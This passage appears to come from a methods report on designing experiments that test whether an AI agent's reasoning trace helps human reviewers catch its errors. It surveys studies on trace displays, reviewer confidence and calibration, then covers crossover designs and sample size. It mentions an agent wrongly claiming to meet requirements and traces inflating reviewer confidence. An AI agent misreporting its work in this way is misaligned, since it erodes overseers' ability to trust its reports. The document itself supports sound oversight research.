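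Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put more emphasis on two other results. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the redesigned trace and 271 with the standard one (g = −0.65, with an interval that includes zero). Their average confidence when they missed an error was 4.82 with the redesigned trace and 3.64 with the standard one (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The researchers conclude that the redesign helped people find errors faster but made them more confident when they were wrong.

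Those comparisons are weak evidence about cause, because participants' answers determined which reviews were included. The balanced design made the two full sets of reviews comparable, but the errors people caught with one trace may differ from those they caught with the other. Suppose an easy error takes three minutes to find and a hard one takes six. If the redesign led people to catch more easy errors and fewer hard ones, the average time to catch an error would fall even if nobody found any particular error faster. Comparisons of confidence have the same problem, because the errors people missed may also differ between the two traces.

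Comparing all the reviews of wrong answers avoids this problem. Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each trace, so the redesign didn't help them catch more. Accuracy was slightly higher with the redesigned trace because participants raised no false alarms with it, compared with two with the standard trace. On all 24 wrong answers, participants averaged 232 seconds and a confidence rating of 4.50 with the redesigned trace, compared with 262 seconds and 3.58 with the standard one. On right answers, time and confidence hardly differed between the two traces.

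People may therefore have become more confident about the agent's wrong answers without catching more of them. The annotations could explain this, because the researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. But 24 reviews per condition from 12 people are too few to establish an effect on confidence or time. Participants saw a trace in both conditions, so the study compares ways of presenting a trace and can't show whether having one helps.

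### Help from an assistant that cites its sources

A larger study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, found clearer time savings from a different kind of help. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues asked 66 law students to review debt cases in which the creditor had requested judgment without a trial. The cases averaged about 55 pages of documents, and the students had to decide whether each case met seven legal requirements. The researchers randomly assigned some students to an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and linked its explanation to quotes and tables in the court filings. The other students had only the filings.

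Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster, saving 12.6 seconds per requirement. They were also 5.6% more accurate, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Most of the larger time savings came when students had to search several pages for a particular fact. They took 33% less time to find the date of the last payment and made 47% fewer errors. They took only 7% less time to determine whether the debtor had agreed to the debt, which they could check in one place, and that difference wasn't significant. In the search model, the citations probably reduced κ by taking students straight to the evidence. A reasoning trace might do the same if it cited the page of the contract that allows a surcharge, but probably not if it only gave reasons why a surcharge was likely.

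The assistant also recommended an answer, and its recommendations were more accurate than the unaided students' answers on every requirement, so students who just copied them would have become both faster and more accurate. Students who used the assistant did at least as well as it did on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that many did more than copy. But the experiment compared the whole assistant with no assistance, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. Adding a trace is also a much smaller change than giving students the assistant, because an invoice reviewer already sees the agent's decision and its log.

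The ten-minute limit also complicates the results, because the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. But the limit probably affected few reviews, since unaided students averaged about 49 seconds per requirement, or under six minutes per case, based on the published figures.

### Long traces

The model's reading time of two minutes is too low for many traces. *When the Chain Breaks* tested error detection on 13 traces with a total of 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each. At 15 words a sentence and 200 words a minute, a trace of that length would take nearly 12 minutes to read.

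The researchers surveyed nine experienced users. After reviewing an example trace with errors, several called such traces too long or repetitive, and four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked claims with a web search or against their own knowledge, which adds time that estimates based on word count leave out. Users also started in different places, one by checking whether the plan was reasonable and another by looking for errors where the model repeated itself.

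Readers can also misjudge how a model spent its effort. *ReTrace* (2025) asked people to estimate what share of a trace the model spent checking its own work. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points when they read the raw text and 0.3 points when they used either of two diagrams of the same trace.

*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that marks possible errors and draws the links between steps. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps, but nobody timed them against readers of the plain text. On the 13 test traces, the tool flagged 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A fair test of the tool would have to include the time reviewers spend checking the false flags, which were about seven in every ten.

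## Measuring reviewers' confidence

Besides recording verdicts and review times, the company asks reviewers how confident they are. These ratings could help it decide which verdicts to recheck, but only if reviewers are more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones. The company can't assume this, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident about most of the defects they missed.

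### What to ask

The question "How confident are you?" could refer to confidence in the verdict, in the agent or in the reviewer's overall performance. A reviewer who notices the unexplained €380 and rejects the payment may be certain of the verdict but no longer trust the agent. The invented company therefore asks a separate question about each of the three.

| Question | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
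| How likely is it that your verdict is right? | After each verdict | 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain) |
| How many of these eight payments did you judge correctly? | After each set of eight | 0 to 8 |
| How far do you trust this agent to pay invoices correctly? | After each set of eight | 1 to 7 |

The first scale starts at 50% because there are only two verdicts, and anyone who thinks theirs is probably wrong should switch.

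In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had participants plan events such as a camping trip. Before and after each task, they asked participants separately about their confidence in the AI and in themselves. In the second of two experiments, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI's advice or to work without it, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often missed important information that it left out. The experiment compared advice with no advice, so it doesn't test the effect of reasoning traces.

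People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In *Critical or Compliant?*, confident wording led people to report fewer errors but left their trust ratings unchanged. Chen and colleagues use "trust" to mean how often participants agreed with the AI, which the invoice test already covers with its hit and false-alarm rates.

### When to ask

Combining the verdict and the confidence rating in one set of buttons, from "definitely faulty" to "definitely correct", can make decisions worse, according to *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024). In one experiment, 40 students glimpsed two squares and decided which contained more dots. They were right 79.2% of the time with two buttons ("left" and "right") and 71.3% with four ("definitely left", "maybe left" and so on). When the question about certainty came after the decision, accuracy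 was 79.8%.

Judging dots is very different from reviewing invoices, but asking for the verdict and the confidence rating separately takes almost no extra effort. The company asks for the verdict first and the rating immediately afterwards. Reviewers explain what they found only after giving the rating, because writing out a reason could change how sure they feel. The experimenters can still combine verdicts and ratings into one scale when they analyse the data.

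A question asked after one decision can affect the next decision. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) gave people an abstract reasoning test with a question after each item. Average scores did not differ between groups. But in the first experiment, people who expected to do well did better when the question contained the word "confident", even if it only asked whether two coloured squares matched. In the second, people who expected to do poorly did worse when they had to say how "confident" they were in their answers.

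Asking how "likely" an answer was to be right had no detectable effect of this kind. This only weakly supports changing the wording, because the direct comparison between the two wordings was not significant either (p = 0.24). The "likely" ratings also matched accuracy less closely than ratings from the other wording did (correlations of 0.44 and 0.68). The company uses "likely" mainly because it needs answers it can treat as probabilities.

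Whatever the wording, reviewers should get the same questions with and without the trace, so that any general effect of asking is the same in both conditions. A confidence question could still change the trace's effect, for example by prompting people to read the trace more critically. The company could check this by omitting the question for a random group of reviewers and comparing the trace's effect on hit rate between that group and the reviewers who were asked.

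### Three ways to score confidence

The calibration gap is average confidence minus the share of verdicts that are right. A positive gap means that reviewers are overconfident. The Brier score measures how far each rating was from the outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

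Suppose reviewers are right 60% of the time and always report 75% confidence. Their calibration gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, and their Brier score is

0.6 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0)² = 0.0375 + 0.225 = 0.2625.

Now suppose the trace raises their confidence to 85% without changing their accuracy. The gap grows to 0.25 and the Brier score worsens to

0.6 × (0.85 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.85 − 0)² = 0.0135 + 0.289 = 0.3025.

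These reviewers are equally sure of everything, so their ratings give the company no help in choosing which verdicts to recheck. The type-2 AUROC measures that kind of help. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which verdicts are right, and 1 means that every right verdict has a higher rating than every wrong one. (The area under the curve in the section on error detection concerns faulty and correct runs, whereas this one concerns right and wrong verdicts.)

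For example, a reviewer gives confidence ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% to three right verdicts and 80% and 60% to two wrong ones. These form six pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher rating in four pairs, the wrong verdict has the higher rating in one, and the ratings tie in one. Counting the tie as half, the type-2 AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. Adding 10 points to every rating leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but widens the calibration gap from 0.16 to 0.26. A trace can therefore make reviewers more overconfident without making their ratings less useful for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

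With eight verdicts per condition, one reviewer's type-2 AUROC is very noisy, and it can't be calculated for a reviewer who gets all eight right. If traces improve accuracy, this will exclude more reviewers in the trace condition. The company should report how many are excluded and rely mainly on the calibration gap and Brier score, which it can calculate for everyone.

### A direct test of traces and confidence

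*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with all these measures. Its 559 participants solved ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They had to use an AI chat window beside the problems at least once per problem.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer alone, a full reasoning trace, or the answer with a summary of the reasoning. They chose problems on which the AI models scored only five out of ten, so participants had good reason not to copy the AI's answers.

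| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Confidence in each answer, out of 100 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Calibration gap | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |
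| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Mean session length | 43 minutes | 51 minutes | 59 minutes |

People with full traces solved fewer problems than either of the other groups and had worse Brier scores (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also overestimated their scores more than people who saw only answers (p = 0.003). Both kinds of reasoning raised trust. The type-2 AUROC was low in every group and did not differ significantly between groups. Every group's average Brier score was also worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 each time. However, the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so participants may not have meant their ratings as probabilities.

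Participants' estimates of their own performance were almost identical with the full trace and with the answer alone (7.91 and 7.92), and so was their confidence in each answer. They overestimated their performance more with the full trace because they solved fewer problems and didn't notice. The researchers conclude that traces inflate people's view of their own performance, but the table suggests that full traces left that view almost unchanged.

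The trace may not have caused the lower score. Participants with full traces used gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, while the other two groups used GPT-5, whose full reasoning is not available. The researchers matched the two models' scores on the ten problems, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have answered those better.

The full-trace display also hid the answer behind a button until the reasoning had appeared. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so if anything they underestimated the harm. That is possible, but some participants may have misread a long trace or skipped the answer.

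Only the comparison between the summary and the answer alone uses the same model in both conditions. There, the summary raised trust by 0.22 points (p = 0.011) but had no detectable effect on scores, overestimation or Brier scores. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the difference in scores from about 0.4 fewer problems to 0.2 more, so a large benefit is unlikely in this task.

The session lengths are harder to interpret because participants who saw reasoning also answered three extra questions about it after every problem. At ten seconds each, those questions would take five minutes in total, while the differences between the groups were 8 and 16 minutes. The extra questions may also have affected how people approached later problems, which is another reason to ask everyone the same questions.

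When people estimate their total score, a few answers can easily distort the average. In an earlier version of their paper, Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) reported that participants overestimated their scores by an average of 3.16 problems with the full trace and 2.37 with the summary. The final analysis had ten fewer people, after the researchers removed participants who, for example, claimed more correct answers than there were problems. Average overestimation was lower in both groups, and the standard deviation for full traces fell from 6.31 to 2.02. The company's software prevents such impossible answers by accepting only whole numbers from 0 to 8.

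The participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment solved problems with an AI's help. They did not audit an agent's finished work and had no action log, and the experiment gives no hit or false-alarm rate for detecting the AI's mistakes.

### Judging an answer with and without its trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a task closer to reviewing. They asked high-school graduates whether an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems were correct, and paid them a small bonus for each correct judgment. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, both with and without the trace. Each condition had 25 participants.

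| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | 45.8% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 53.1% |
| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 39.6% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 32.3% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, full traces made people accept more right answers but hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.16 with the answer alone to 0.57 with the full trace, about the same as with arguments for and against the answer (0.54), which the researchers recommend. For full traces, these figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The groups were small, the figures are imprecise, and participants had no log or documents to check, but the results are a reason not to assume that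 traces only persuade.

The same study does suggest that whether people feel a trace helped them is a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answer. When participants said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This doesn't show that the feeling misled them, since people may call a trace helpful because they already agree with its answer.

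### Fluency as an explanation

Fernandes and colleagues explain their results with processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. On this account, readers find a smooth explanation easy and pleasant to read, and mistake that ease for a sign that they have understood the problem and solved it well.

To test this, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through another measure, in this case ratings of how interesting and exciting the AI was to use. Traces and summaries each raised these appeal ratings by 0.45 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of appeal was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.067 standard deviations (95% interval 0.018 to 0.129), or roughly 0.14 of a problem out of ten. Trust had no significant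 indirect effect once the analysis included appeal.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but people who enjoyed the AI may still differ in other ways from people who didn't. Participants rated the AI after finishing the problems, so some may have enjoyed it because they thought they had done well. Others may give high ratings to everything, including their own performance. Trust and appeal were also closely correlated (r = 0.65), and trust had an indirect effect when the researchers analysed it alone, so it is hard to say which of the two matters.

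The unchanged estimates are a bigger problem for the fluency explanation. If fluent traces made people feel more successful, participants with full traces should have given higher estimates than those with answers alone. Their worse performance is unlikely to have hidden this effect, because participants' estimates barely tracked their scores in any condition (correlations of about 0.1 or less). Going by that relationship, solving 0.72 fewer problems would lower an estimate by less than 0.1.

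The earlier version of the paper suggests two other explanations. One is that long traces overload readers, but the groups reported similar workloads in the final results. The other is that reasoning anchors people to the model's conclusion, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of fluency. Raw traces also aren't always fluent. Bhambri and colleagues' readers found DeepSeek R1's traces more frustrating than summaries, and some participants in *ReTrace* became more doubtful when they saw a model repeatedly check itself.

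A better test would randomly assign reviewers to read either the invoice agent's original trace or a version in smoother prose with the same length, facts and doubts. If the smoother version raised confidence but not accuracy, fluency would be the likely cause of the added confidence.

### When higher confidence is warranted

Reviewers should become more confident if the trace makes them more accurate. If accuracy in the earlier example rose from 60% to 70% while confidence rose from 75% to 85%, the calibration gap would stay at 0.15 and the Brier score would improve from 0.2625 to 0.2325. Higher confidence would also be an improvement for reviewers who had underestimated their accuracy.

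*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports two experiments that suggest explanations can have either result. In the staged experiment described earlier, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence about the same. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 (p = 0.010) without making them more accurate, so the extra confidence was unwarranted.

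In the other experiment, 80 people answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. Those who saw its answer with an explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also corrected more of its mistakes (47.5% vs. 27.5%), so greater confidence would have been justified. This result is much more favourable than the summary result in *Explaining Too Much?*, which used similar problems, but it comes from only 20 people per group. Neither LSAT experiment included an action log.

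Longer explanations may be particularly likely to make reviewers overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace may also have made people more confident in wrong answers.

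How confident reviewers should be also depends on how common errors are. In the company's earlier results, reviewers with only the log flagged 40% of faulty runs and 10% of correct ones. At those rates, when half the runs are faulty, 80% of their flags and 60% of their approvals are right. If only 1% were faulty, about 4% of their flags and 99% of their approvals would be right. A reviewer who is 80% sure of every flag would be well calibrated in a test where half the runs are faulty, but badly overconfident in daily work where 1% are. The company can't assume that a calibration gap measured in the test will hold in daily use, even if the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

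### Judging before seeing the trace

Fernandes and colleagues propose that people should form their own view before they see a model's reasoning. In the invoice test, reviewers would judge the payment from the log, then see the trace and decide whether to change their verdict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment gives this idea some support. People who first estimated an apartment's price on their own were no worse at correcting the model's mistake when they could see how the model worked than when they couldn't.

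*Explaining Too Much?* did not test the proposal. Its button delayed the AI's answer until after participants had seen the reasoning, and they didn't have to record their own view first. About 21% of people with full traces and 29% with summaries described working out their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's. They chose to work that way, so comparing their scores with other people's would not show whether the method helps.

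Experimenters also cannot identify careful reviewers by asking them. Across all 559 participants, those who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.18).

An early verdict could also make reviewers stubborn. In the visual puzzles, participants' odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence. That is sensible when the participant is right, but a reviewer who has confidently approved the €4,180 may dismiss a trace showing that the agent never found the contract.

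Recording reviewers' verdicts both before and after they read the trace lets experimenters see changes that a total would hide. Suppose reviewers flag 40 of 100 faulty runs from the log. After reading the trace, they flag another 10 that they had approved, but withdraw 8 of their original flags. The hit rate rises by only 2 points, although 18 verdicts changed. The experimenters could then examine which traces helped reviewers find errors and which persuaded them to dismiss errors they had already found.

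Some of those changes might come from taking a second look at the payment. To separate this from the effect of the trace, the company would ask everyone for a verdict from the log, then randomly choose whether to add the trace or show the log again. Either way, reviewers would give a second verdict and confidence rating.

That comparison measures what a trace adds after reviewers have committed to an initial verdict. To find out whether committing first is better, the company needs another group that sees the log and trace together from the start. It should compare both groups' final verdicts and total review times, since an extra decision on every payment is worthwhile only if it prevents enough mistakes.

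## Crossover designs, sample size and analysis

Some reviewers are much better at spotting errors than others. If one group reviews payments with traces and another reviews them without, part of any difference in results will reflect who happened to be in each group. The invented company reduces this problem with a crossover design, in which every reviewer works under both conditions, so it can compare each person's results with and without traces.

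### Four groups of reviewers

The company divides its 16 runs into two sets of eight. Each set contains four correct runs and four with a seeded error, one of each kind. The sets should be about equally long and, judging by the pilot with the log display, about equally hard. A computer randomly assigns the reviewers to four groups of equal size.

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
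| 1 | Log only, set A | Log and trace, set B |
| 2 | Log and trace, set A | Log only, set B |
| 3 | Log only, set B | Log and trace, set A |
| 4 | Log and trace, set B | Log only, set A |

No reviewer sees a run twice, and each set appears equally often with each display and in each half of the session. If the company has a faulty and a correct version of every run, it can split each group in two and swap the versions for one half, which makes eight groups.

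Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, describe an experiment on disguising source code that used the same four-group layout, with two programs in place of the two sets of runs. In their own experiment, 22 students tried two ways of testing software in sessions a week apart. They couldn't rotate the programs, because students might have told each other about the faults between sessions. Everyone worked on the same program in the first week and the other in the second, so they couldn't distinguish a difference between the programs from a change between the weeks. The company's reviewers finish both halves in one session, which makes rotation easier.

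Reviewers may improve with practice in the second half, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did, or do worse because they are tired. A change that would occur under either condition is a period effect. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* gives the example of a headache study in which the weather changes between the two periods. If every patient took drug A first, a difference between the drugs could come entirely from the weather.

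Suppose traces raise the hit rate from 40% to 55%, and practice adds 10 points in the second half.

| Order | First half | Second half | Trace minus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log first | 40% (log) | 65% (trace) | +25 |
| Trace first | 55% (trace) | 50% (log) | +5 |

The average of 25 and 5 is 15, which is the true effect of the trace. Practice adds 10 points to the difference in one order and subtracts 10 in the other, so averaging cancels it out. A company that gave everyone the log first would report a gain of 25 points. Vegas and colleagues mention an experiment with this kind of fixed order, in which every programmer wrote tests after the code for the first two sets of tasks and before the code for the remaining six.

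Averaging the two orders fully removes the effect of practice only if practice adds the same number of points with and without the trace. The two orders must also get equal weight, even if a few more people complete one than the other.

### What reviewers carry over

Averaging over orders doesn't remove carryover, which is an effect of the first condition that persists into the second. For example, a reviewer might learn from the trace for the invoice with no stated currency that the agent sometimes guesses. In the second half, with only the log, that reviewer may check the currency of every payment, so the trace would improve results in the condition without traces.

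Suppose this lesson adds 8 percentage points to the hit rate of reviewers who move from traces to logs, and reviewers who start with logs learn nothing comparable.

| Order | First half | Second half | Trace minus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log first | 40% (log) | 65% (trace) | +25 |
| Trace first | 55% (trace) | 58% (log) | −3 |

The average is now 11 points instead of 15. In general,

bias = ½ × (carryover from the log − carryover from the trace) = ½ × (0 − 8) = −4 points.

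If starting with the log also added 8 points to the second half, the differences would be 33 and −3, and the average would be 15 again, because carryover biases the estimate only when it differs between the two orders.

The bias can also make traces look more helpful than they are. Reviewers who have come to rely on the trace to find problems may check less when they have only the log. If that lowered their hit rate with the log from 50% to 42%, the differences would be 25 and 13 points, and the estimate would rise to 19 points.

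Stephen Senn, a statistician who wrote a textbook on crossover trials, writes in *Testing Times* (2020) that carryover usually makes a treatment look less effective. In a comment on the article, the statistician Andy Grieve adds that carryover is extremely unlikely to exceed the treatment's effect. If that holds for traces, a helpful carryover of at most 15 points would leave an estimate of at least 7.5, so the company would underestimate the benefit but still find one. However, Grieve was discussing medical trials, and what a reviewer learns from reading eight traces could help more in later reviews than the traces helped at the time.

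Moods can carry over as well as knowledge. Vegas and colleagues discuss an experiment in which programmers who knew Java also had to use Scala, which was new to them. Those who started with Scala might get stuck and then start the Java task in a bad mood. Reviewers who start with eight long traces might also be fed up by the second half.

A two-period crossover also can't distinguish carryover from other reasons the trace's effect might change between halves. For example, if reviewers hurry towards the end and skip the traces, the trace will help less in the second half even without any carryover.

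### Why a break isn't enough

Drug trials deal with carryover by leaving a gap, called a washout period, between the two treatments. The University of Edinburgh's *Cross-Over Trials* cites a recommendation that the gap last five half-lives. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, so about 3% remains after five.

Knowledge doesn't disappear on a schedule like this. Vegas and colleagues argue that a washout period isn't possible in software engineering because people can't unlearn a technique. StatTools' *Cross Over Trials Explained* raises the same concern about educational interventions, which may change people permanently. The Edinburgh page advises against crossovers for treatments that could cure the disease, since a cured patient would start the second period without it.

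In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover. If he is right, a crossover cannot fully prevent carryover from what reviewers learn from traces. A break between halves is still worthwhile because it lets reviewers recover from a tiring set of traces.

The company can also give all reviewers the same training before the first half, using a checklist and two practice runs, one with each display. Reviewers then have less to learn from traces and carry into the second half. But the training could also shrink the trace's immediate benefit, so it should resemble the training reviewers get at work.

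### Testing for carryover first

In 1965, the statistician Grizzle proposed checking for carryover first and then choosing the analysis based on the result. This two-stage procedure became standard in medicine.

The company would first add up each reviewer's hits over both halves. Every reviewer has worked under both conditions, so the average totals of the log-first and trace-first reviewers should be about equal unless carryover differs. If the averages differ significantly at the 10% level, the company would discard the second-half data and compare the first halves as in an experiment with separate groups. Otherwise, it would analyse the data as a crossover.

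Freeman showed in 1989 that the two-stage procedure produces too many false positives. Senn illustrates the problem by simulating 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no difference between the treatments and no carryover. A test at the 5% level should give false positives in about 50 of them. The ordinary crossover analysis gave 50 and the two-stage procedure gave 91.

The extra errors came from the 99 trials in which the carryover test was significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 10% level. In 48 of them, the first-period comparison then gave a false positive.

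This happens because both tests use the first-period results. Suppose that, by chance, more of the good reviewers start with traces. That group's totals across both periods are higher, so the company concludes there is carryover and keeps only the first-period results. But the better reviewers had the traces in that period, so traces appear to help. The ordinary crossover analysis would have avoided this error by comparing each reviewer's results with and without traces.

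The carryover test can also miss real carryover, because it compares different people and so has little power. Vegas and colleagues cite D'Angelo's review of 324 crossover trials, which found 37 significant carryover tests at the 10% level for one outcome and 34 for another. Chance alone should have produced about 32 for each. These figures give little evidence of carryover in those trials, but they don't rule it out.

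Senn complains in *Viewpoint* that researchers still use the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Vegas and colleagues advise using all the data even when the carryover test is significant, but in their summary of good practices they leave researchers to decide whether to keep only the first period. Deciding after seeing the test result would bring back the problem Freeman identified.

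The company should instead choose the crossover analysis in advance and keep to it. It can also report the first-half comparison, whatever the result.

Another option is to add reviewers who keep the same display throughout, as in an experiment by Dias-Neto and Travassos that Vegas and colleagues describe. In the invoice example, reviewers with the log in both halves would have a second-half hit rate of 50%, and those who moved from traces to the log would have 58%, so the carryover would be 8 points. Measuring this gap precisely takes many reviewers because the comparison is between different people.

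### When to use separate groups

Senn says that the use of crossovers must rest on knowledge of the treatment, though he doesn't advise against them in general. In *The AB/BA crossover*, he adds that any rational analysis will depend on assumptions about carryover. If the pilot suggests that traces teach reviewers new checks, the company should probably use a between-subjects design, with separate groups that each see only one display.

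Using separate groups also resembles daily work more closely. A company that adopts traces will probably show them with every payment, and reviewers will develop habits, such as reading the trace first or checking whatever it mentions. Those habits are part of the effect the company cares about, but reviewers in the crossover have little time to form them because they change displays after eight runs. These reviewers also see the trace appear or disappear halfway through, so some may guess what the experiment is about.

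But separate groups require many more people. Vegas and colleagues recommend repeating an experiment with a different design to find out whether carryover mattered. The company could start with a crossover and, if traces look useful, run a larger trial with separate groups before changing how it reviews payments. Similar results from both trials would suggest that carryover was small.

### Designs in the published experiments

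Searches of research preprints up to September 2026 found no crossover experiment that varied whether reviewers saw an agent's reasoning while keeping the action log the same. The searches may have missed studies published only in journals. The table lists the closest experiments found.

| Study | Design | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Each person used two trace displays, in balanced order | A condition without the trace |
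| Dissanayake and colleagues | Each person reviewed correct code, silent defects and visible failures | Any variation in the reasoning shown |
| Lim and colleagues | Each person judged six formats of reasoning, in random order | A condition without reasoning, and an action log |
| *ReTrace* | Each person read traces in three displays | A condition without reasoning, and an action log |
| Schröppel | Separate groups saw two versions of the reasoning | A condition without reasoning, and an action log |
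| Palod and colleagues | Separate groups saw an answer alone or with one of several explanations | An action log |
| Chen and colleagues | Separate groups saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning | An action log |

The experiments in which each person worked under several conditions all showed some reasoning in every condition. The experiments that withheld reasoning from some people compared separate groups and did not include an agent log.

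*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews other research on how people read agents' traces, including a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. It also describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they could correct them. Going by these descriptions, neither study isolated the effect of reasoning text.

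### How many reviewers

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 55%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each reviewer judges four seeded errors per condition. The company also assumes a correlation of 0.2 between any two of the same reviewer's verdicts on faulty runs, so a reviewer who catches one error is somewhat more likely to catch another.

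For a crossover, the approximate number of reviewers is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (1 − ρ) ÷ (m × D²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, D is the difference between them, m is the number of seeded errors per condition and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Filling in the numbers gives

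n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) × 0.8 ÷ (4 × 0.0225) = 34.

The company would round this up to 36 so that each of the four groups has nine people.

With separate groups, the correlation makes the experiment less efficient. Four verdicts from one person provide less information than four from different people, and nobody serves as their own comparison. The factor (1 − ρ) becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ, or 1.6, and the result is the number in each group:

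n = 7.85 × 0.4875 × 1.6 ÷ (4 × 0.0225) = 68.

That makes 136 reviewers in total, four times as many as in the crossover. The comparison slightly favors the crossover, because each person in the separate groups judges only eight runs instead of 16. If they also judged 16, all with the same display, the company would need about 102 reviewers, still three times as many.

The advantage of a crossover design depends on how consistently each person performs from one period to the next. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021) analysed 35 crossover experiments in software engineering. They estimated the average correlation between a person's scores in the two periods at only 0.2 to 0.3, although they had expected people who did well in one period to do well in the other.

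The 0.2 in the invoice example is instead a correlation between single verdicts. A score based on four verdicts is more stable, so a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts implies one of 0.5 between a reviewer's two scores. The example is therefore more optimistic than Kitchenham and colleagues' results. If the correlation between scores were 0.25, the correlation between verdicts would be about 0.08, and the company would need 39 reviewers in a crossover or 105 in separate groups.

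Kitchenham and colleagues point out that a crossover needs fewer people even when a person's two scores are unrelated, because everyone provides a score in each condition. They suspect that short training and toy tasks may explain the low correlations, and recommend training people more thoroughly and tracking their progress before the test. Inconsistent performance would also be a problem in a study with separate groups, because the task would be a poor measure of skill.

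### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the seeded errors as interchangeable. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some silent defects were far harder to catch than others. The crossover controls for most of this variation, because each run appears equally often with and without its trace. But the trace may also help more on some runs than on others, and adding reviewers doesn't remove that variation.

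Suppose the trace's effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With eight seeded errors, that variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 20 ÷ √8, or about 7 points. A 95% interval for the effect on invoices in general would extend at least 14 points either way, however many people took part. With 32 seeded errors, that minimum would fall to about 7 points.

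The company could prepare four different pairs of sets and give each reviewer one pair, so nobody would have to review all 32. With four groups for each pair, 48 reviewers would make groups of three. Preparing four times as many runs is a lot of work, but it may be a better use of money than recruiting more reviewers to judge the same eight errors.

The effect of traces may also vary between reviewers. If the standard deviation of that variation is 20 points, the crossover needs about 48 people instead of 34.

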